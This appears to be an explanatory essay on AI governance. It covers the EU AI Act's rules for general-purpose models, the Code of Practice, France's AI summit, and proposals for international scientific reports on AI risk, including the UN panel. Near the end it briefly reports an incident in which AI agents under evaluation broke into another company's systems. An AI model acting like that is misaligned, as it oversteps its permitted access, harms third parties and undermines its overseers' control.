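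Most of the article's advice on general-purpose models concerned what their developers should tell the firms that build on them. Existing safety standards assume that one company controls the data, design and testing. A firm that builds a hiring program on someone else's model controls little of this, and may be unable to remove a bias by training the model further. Pouget and Zuhdi wanted such firms to receive a standard set of information on the training data, potential biases and measured performance, along with criteria for deciding whether a model suits a high-risk use.

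They saw a parallel in IEC 62304, a standard for medical software. Under this standard, a manufacturer that includes another company's software in a device must assess that software's safety from its documentation. If the documentation is inadequate, the manufacturer must add its own risk analysis, tests and controls. They also urged standards bodies to explain how far existing standards apply to general-purpose models, perhaps in technical reports, because a full standard usually takes about three years.

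### The negotiations of 2023

The Act nearly left these models without binding rules. The Commission's 2021 draft regulated AI according to its use. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to regulate all foundation models, as negotiators then called them, whatever their use. In November, France, Germany and Italy rejected a Commission compromise with light rules for most models and stricter ones for the most capable. They wanted developers to publish certain information and sign codes of conduct, initially with no penalties, according to TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. This was a reversal for France, which had proposed rules for the models in 2022 while chairing the council of national governments.

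The three governments said they wanted to protect innovation, and two of them had a domestic company to protect, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, warned that giant companies could cope with heavy regulation while smaller ones struggled. Cédric O, formerly President Macron's minister for digital affairs, lobbied for Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, objected on principle. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage", he said in a statement quoted by Willison (2023), pointing out that governments ban malware but not C, a programming language people can use to write it.

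Supporters of binding rules replied that a fault in a model spreads to everything built on it. Schaake (2023) argued in *Is the EU's landmark AI bill doomed?* that unless the law dealt with faults at the source, start-ups using the models could face legal liability or very high compliance costs. Meyer (2023) reported in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said even self-regulation would need minimum standards on transparency and cybersecurity, and that these were what Parliament was asking for.

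Mensch's point about usage has merit, and it is much the same as Pouget and Zuhdi's first difficulty, that it is hard to say what makes a model safe without knowing its use. The comparison with C is weaker. A programmer can inspect a program written in C, but a firm that rents access to GPT-4 can't inspect the model or its training data. The firm has to get that information from someone else, and the developer can refuse to provide it unless the law requires it.

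Pouget (2023) commented on the dispute in *Biden's AI Order Is Much-Needed Assurance for the EU* on 1 November, just before the talks broke down. He explained that some governments saw the push for strict rules as an attempt by leading American companies to keep out competitors, and doubted that the United States would ever restrain its own industry. He hoped that President Biden's new executive order, which required developers of advanced AI to share information with the government, would show Europeans that they were not acting alone. The order didn't prevent the November revolt, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

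Pouget proposed that the EU put the structure of the rules into the Act and leave the details to delegated acts, which let the Commission amend parts of a law without the full legislative procedure. The deal negotiators reached in December 2023 has some of this flexibility. All providers of general-purpose AI models must document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to those models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a figure the Commission can update.

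The deal also included a code of practice, but only as a way for companies to show that they comply. The duties themselves are binding, which the three governments had tried to prevent.

### The Code of Practice

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It appeared in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha among the signatories. Executives at Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha had argued against any regulation of general-purpose models. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

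The Code matches Pouget and Zuhdi's advice most closely on documentation. Signatories keep a standard set of information about each model and give the relevant parts to firms that build on it. The Act's own minimum list includes the type and origin of the training data (SpringLex, 2024), but not biases or measured performance, which Pouget and Zuhdi also wanted. These firms can ask for anything else they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and signatories should normally reply within 14 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*. Signatories can still withhold trade secrets.

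The Code's commitments apply to the model's developer, so they do not help a company building a hiring program on the model decide whether it is good enough. The company can learn where the training data came from, but it must wait for the harmonised standards on accuracy and robustness to get a way to test the finished product.

The safety and security chapter addresses the state of the art mostly by setting out a process. Each signatory writes a framework that defines levels of systemic risk, explains which it considers acceptable and describes its safeguards for each level. It must assess a model against this framework before release and add safeguards if the risk is too high. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". But the companies choose the limits themselves, and according to the text in the Future of Life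 Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge". The Code does not answer Pouget and Zuhdi's earlier question of whether any proven method was adequate.

The experts who led the drafting of the chapter were themselves worried about how the rules would work. They had written it for five to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10²⁵ mark within a few years. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, much as Pouget and Zuhdi had called for more experts at the national authorities. Under the timetable published with the Code, the AI Office could enforce the rules against new models from August 2026, and can do so against older ones from August 2027.

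## France's AI summit and international assessments of AI risk

France's attempt to weaken the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models was part of a wider disagreement with the United States and Britain. Pouget (2024) examined the French position in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* in July 2024, seven months before France was due to host an international AI summit.

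The first summit in the series, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, focused on the most capable systems and the danger that people might misuse them or lose control of them. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration on these risks. Leading companies made voluntary commitments, and several governments set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models. Pouget described this as a "securitization" of AI, led by the US and UK. France signed the declaration, but he thought the country was resisting the policies that followed.

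Pouget found the reasons in a report by France's government-appointed AI commission, whose leader was also organising the summit. The commission treated the gravest risks largely as hype. It suggested that warnings about them served to justify rules that would shut out newcomers and protect the companies that already dominated AI, most of them American. For example, a US order required American providers of computing power to tell the government when foreigners trained powerful models. The commission saw this as a way to slow foreign developers and make economic espionage easier. Pouget remarked that the commission seemed unimpressed that the United States had also imposed reporting rules on its own companies.

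President Macron's alternative was an "open" ecosystem in which companies and researchers share software and models. Pouget found this appealing and thought France was well placed to promote it. Mistral, valued at $2 billion, was building competitive open-source models. Many governments worried more about missing AI's benefits than about its future dangers, and like them, France could not take a strong AI industry for granted. China and India also found France less judgmental than the United States or the EU.

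France still needed its own position on risk. Experts and the public both favoured caution, and the AI Act would oblige France to regulate misuse and loss of control whatever its commission thought. Pouget advised France to build on the broader risks that the commission accepted: concentrated power, disrupted labour markets, and the loss of languages and cultures. France would then have to show that openness dealt with these risks better than security rules did, and that it was not just protecting French companies.

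Openness addresses some of these risks better than others. Open models let more companies and countries build AI, which makes them less dependent on a few suppliers. It is harder to see how open models would protect jobs. And once a developer has released a model for download, nobody can take it back from a person who misuses it.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Its priorities included avoiding market concentration and shaping the future of work, so France took up two of the risks Pouget had listed. The US and UK did not sign. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. Pouget had warned that France would antagonise its allies if it backed away from their existing agreements on risk.

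Pouget had not foreseen the American objection. He had treated Washington and London as partners in a campaign about security, but by the time of the summit Donald Trump was president, and Vice President JD Vance told the audience in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The new administration refused to sign, although it shared some of France's impatience with talk of risk.

### Two earlier articles on American policy

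Pouget had written about Washington's approach twice in 2023. In May, *Reconciling the U.S. Approach to AI* (Pouget and O'Shaughnessy 2023) tried to correct two misreadings of American policy. Because the United States had no equivalent of the AI Act, some observers assumed that it had done nothing substantial. Others treated a single document, such as the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, as the whole strategy. The article described American policy as a mosaic of narrow laws and separate agency approaches, and said it would probably stay that way.

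President Biden's executive order of October 2023 brought some of these efforts together, and Pouget welcomed it as a reassurance to Europe. But it rested on presidential authority, so Trump could revoke it without Congress. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says in *Regulating AI in the Evolving Transatlantic Landscape* that the new approach puts rapid deployment and economic dominance ahead of oversight. The May article's prediction has held up better than that reassurance.

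### Why one report would not be enough

Governments will struggle to act together on AI risks if they disagree about which ones are real. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, held a workshop on how to reach a shared scientific view of these risks internationally. In August, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) published the resulting paper, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. Pouget contributed equally with Claire Dennis of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Jon Bateman of Carnegie and Robert Trager of the Oxford group were core contributors. The paper has 24 authors and carries a note that authorship does not imply agreement with every point.

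They started from what is now the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government had commissioned at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, chaired it, and an interim version had appeared in May 2024. Pouget and his co-authors considered it the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of advanced AI's risks, but they saw several limitations:

- It covered only advanced, general-purpose AI, leaving out systems such as facial recognition that were already affecting many people.
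- It dealt with risks and not benefits. Ireland's representative on the advisory panel objected that the general tone was "excessively negative".
- Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich. The British government had set the procedures alone and given Bengio full editorial control.
- The writers could use only published sources, while companies kept much of the newest data to themselves.
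- The mandate lasted one year.

Correcting one of these faults tends to make another worse. A broader report would win support from governments that care more about jobs or economic growth, but it would take longer and give governments more to disagree about. The US and UK might also object that it diluted the discussion of risk. Official assessments usually rely on peer-reviewed research, but AI moves so fast that important research often appears outside journals. Company data is more recent, but companies decide what to share.

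Scientific independence is also in tension with political support. Independent scientists can work quickly and discuss uncertain forecasts that governments might prefer to leave out. Governments are more likely to accept findings they helped write, but their involvement brings delay and bargaining. Critics have accused the UN's climate panel of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise.

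Since no organisation could satisfy all these demands, Pouget and colleagues recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad report on AI's benefits and risks over a multi-year cycle, with member states closely involved throughout. A separate body would publish a report on advanced AI at least once a year. Independent academics would control its text, and governments might only endorse the list of questions.

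That November, Pouget returned to the proposal in *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, published on the OECD's AI website, and gave figures for the dependence on industry. Companies had produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and universities 15. The share of people with new AI doctorates who stayed in academia had fallen from 42% in 2011 to less than 20% by 2022. The August paper had suggested that trusted intermediaries, perhaps the safety institutes, could collect company data and remove sensitive details before passing it to scientists. Pouget also stressed that time was short. The climate panel had taken nearly a decade to launch and two more years to publish its first report, while some people in the industry expected human-level AI within three years.

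### Models for the UN and hosts for the independent report

For the UN report, the paper compared the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), its counterpart for biodiversity (IPBES), and the UN's scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR).

| Body | What governments do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Climate (IPCC) | 195 states approve the summary line by line | Takes five to seven years and has become more politicised |
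| Biodiversity (IPBES) | States set the scope and approve the summary, usually in less detail | Less consistent and less relevant to policy |
| Radiation (UNSCEAR) | States supply data, commission reports and review drafts, but do not approve them | Suits a stable science with few economic questions attached |

Pouget and his co-authors preferred the climate panel's model but conceded that it might be too ambitious. One drawback is that governments bargain over the wording of the panel's summaries. According to *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, China proposed replacing "the phase-out of fossil fuels" in one summary with narrower wording about coal power and inefficient subsidies, while Saudi Arabia and India wanted to remove the phrase entirely. The approved summary uses "phase-out" once, about facilities with high emissions. In November 2023 the president of that year's UN climate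 talks said there was "no science" behind demands to phase out fossil fuels. Bremer and Wagner, who know the panel well, wrote in *A Model at its Limits* that it arguably faces an identity crisis.

The independent report needed a permanent host institution. The paper rated three candidates on competence, independence, robustness (whether political or commercial disputes could distort the work) and global inclusiveness.

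| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The network was the natural successor because the British institute had run the first report and had close links with AI companies. But it was new, and its members were ten friendly countries and the EU. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, had long produced annual technical reports, but China was not a member and was unlikely to join the work as an equal. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations from around the world, was the most independent from governments. But it usually raises money project by project, so its funders might gain influence over the report.

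The paper acknowledged that its ratings were rough first judgements. The "strong" rating for the network's robustness now looks generous. It was based on the assumption that a small, technical group of friendly governments would avoid dramatic disagreements. Within a year, Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names and had begun to disagree with France about the purpose of AI summits.

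The two reports were supposed to help each other without becoming dependent. The UN could formally request the independent report each year, and the two bodies could share experts or give each other observer status. But the independent report should not have to wait for the UN's, and the UN should also draw on other sources, or some member states might feel excluded. Formal links were not essential, since the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change commissioned by the British government, had influenced the UN's work without them.

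### The case for a single scientific body

Many people who wanted "an IPCC for AI" had something simpler in mind. The article *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, on the website of Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft AI, called for an independent, expert-led body to tell governments what AI can do and what is coming. SpaceDaily reported in September 2024 that the UN's advisers had also asked for a group of scientists modelled on the IPCC, the UN's climate panel.

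Governments approve the IPCC's most widely read pages, so it is not independent in this sense. Pouget regarded that as a strength, arguing in *The Science of AI Is Too Important to Be Left to the Scientists* that scientific independence often leads to political irrelevance on global issues.

Independence is still desirable, because if governments can change the text, readers cannot tell which sentences reflect the evidence and which reflect a bargain. United Nations University (2025) recommended that such scientific bodies stay independent and avoid prescribing policy, while making their findings useful for decisions. Having a single body also avoids some practical problems, since two reports would need many of the same experts, and governments could cite whichever report suited them if the two disagreed.

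The 2024 paper partly accepted the case. It opposed giving the UN both reports because UN staff seemed unlikely to match the British institute's technical knowledge, and because a political process in the same institution might compromise the scientists. But if only one process were possible, it said, a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most viable option.

In May 2025 Trager helped write the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, a plan for combining the two functions. Experts would draft an annual report, and a separate advisory council would review it and could add footnotes recording dissent. Footnotes have a clear advantage over line-by-line negotiation because they leave the scientists' wording in place.

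### What governments set up

The UN was already moving towards a panel when the 2024 paper appeared. One of its advisory bodies had recommended a panel, and the proposal was in drafts of the Global Digital Compact, a technology agreement that member states adopted that September. Costa Rica and Spain then led negotiations over the panel's terms, which The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) called "arduous". The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members came from more than 2,600 applicants, according to Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, co-chair the panel.

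The UN Scientific Panel on AI has the breadth that Pouget and his co-authors wanted. Its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights, security and child safety. The report's central warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities.

On the role of governments, the UN did almost the opposite of what the paper recommended. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026), he recounts that these countries wanted governments to have some say in administering the panel and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any means for governments to influence it. In the climate and biodiversity panels, an assembly of all member states sets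 the rules, and governments approve the summaries. The AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must write its rules, and governments discuss the finished report at a separate meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first held in Geneva in July 2026.

The UN has moved faster under this arrangement than the paper predicted. The preliminary report came out four months after the panel's first meeting. In September the panel published a brief on a security breach that summer, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises its findings. A UN body with a broad remit can evidently address advanced AI promptly, at least when governments do not have to approve the text. However, such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than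 the annual reports, and the first comprehensive report is not due until 2027.

Political support is less secure. The United States and Paraguay voted against the panel in the General Assembly, and the United States called it "significant overreach". That fits the paper's warning that a scientist-led UN process might fail to gain the legitimacy the UN can offer. But a larger role for governments might not have won US support, since in January 2026 the US government announced its withdrawal from the climate and biodiversity panels, where it had a say over the summaries.

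The panel's independence is also in question, even though governments do not control it. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report left open how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence.

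The *International AI Safety Report* has continued much as the 2024 paper advised, with full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 and shorter updates in between. It still lacked the permanent international host that the paper had recommended. The UK's AI Security Institute still provided the secretariat for the second edition, so the report depended on one government for its staff. The paper had proposed this arrangement only until another host was ready.

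The world therefore has two regular scientific reports on AI, as Pouget and his co-authors had hoped, but scientists control the text of both. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the panel that writes the other. The paper had suggested sharing experts to coordinate the two reports, but because Bengio helps lead both, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.
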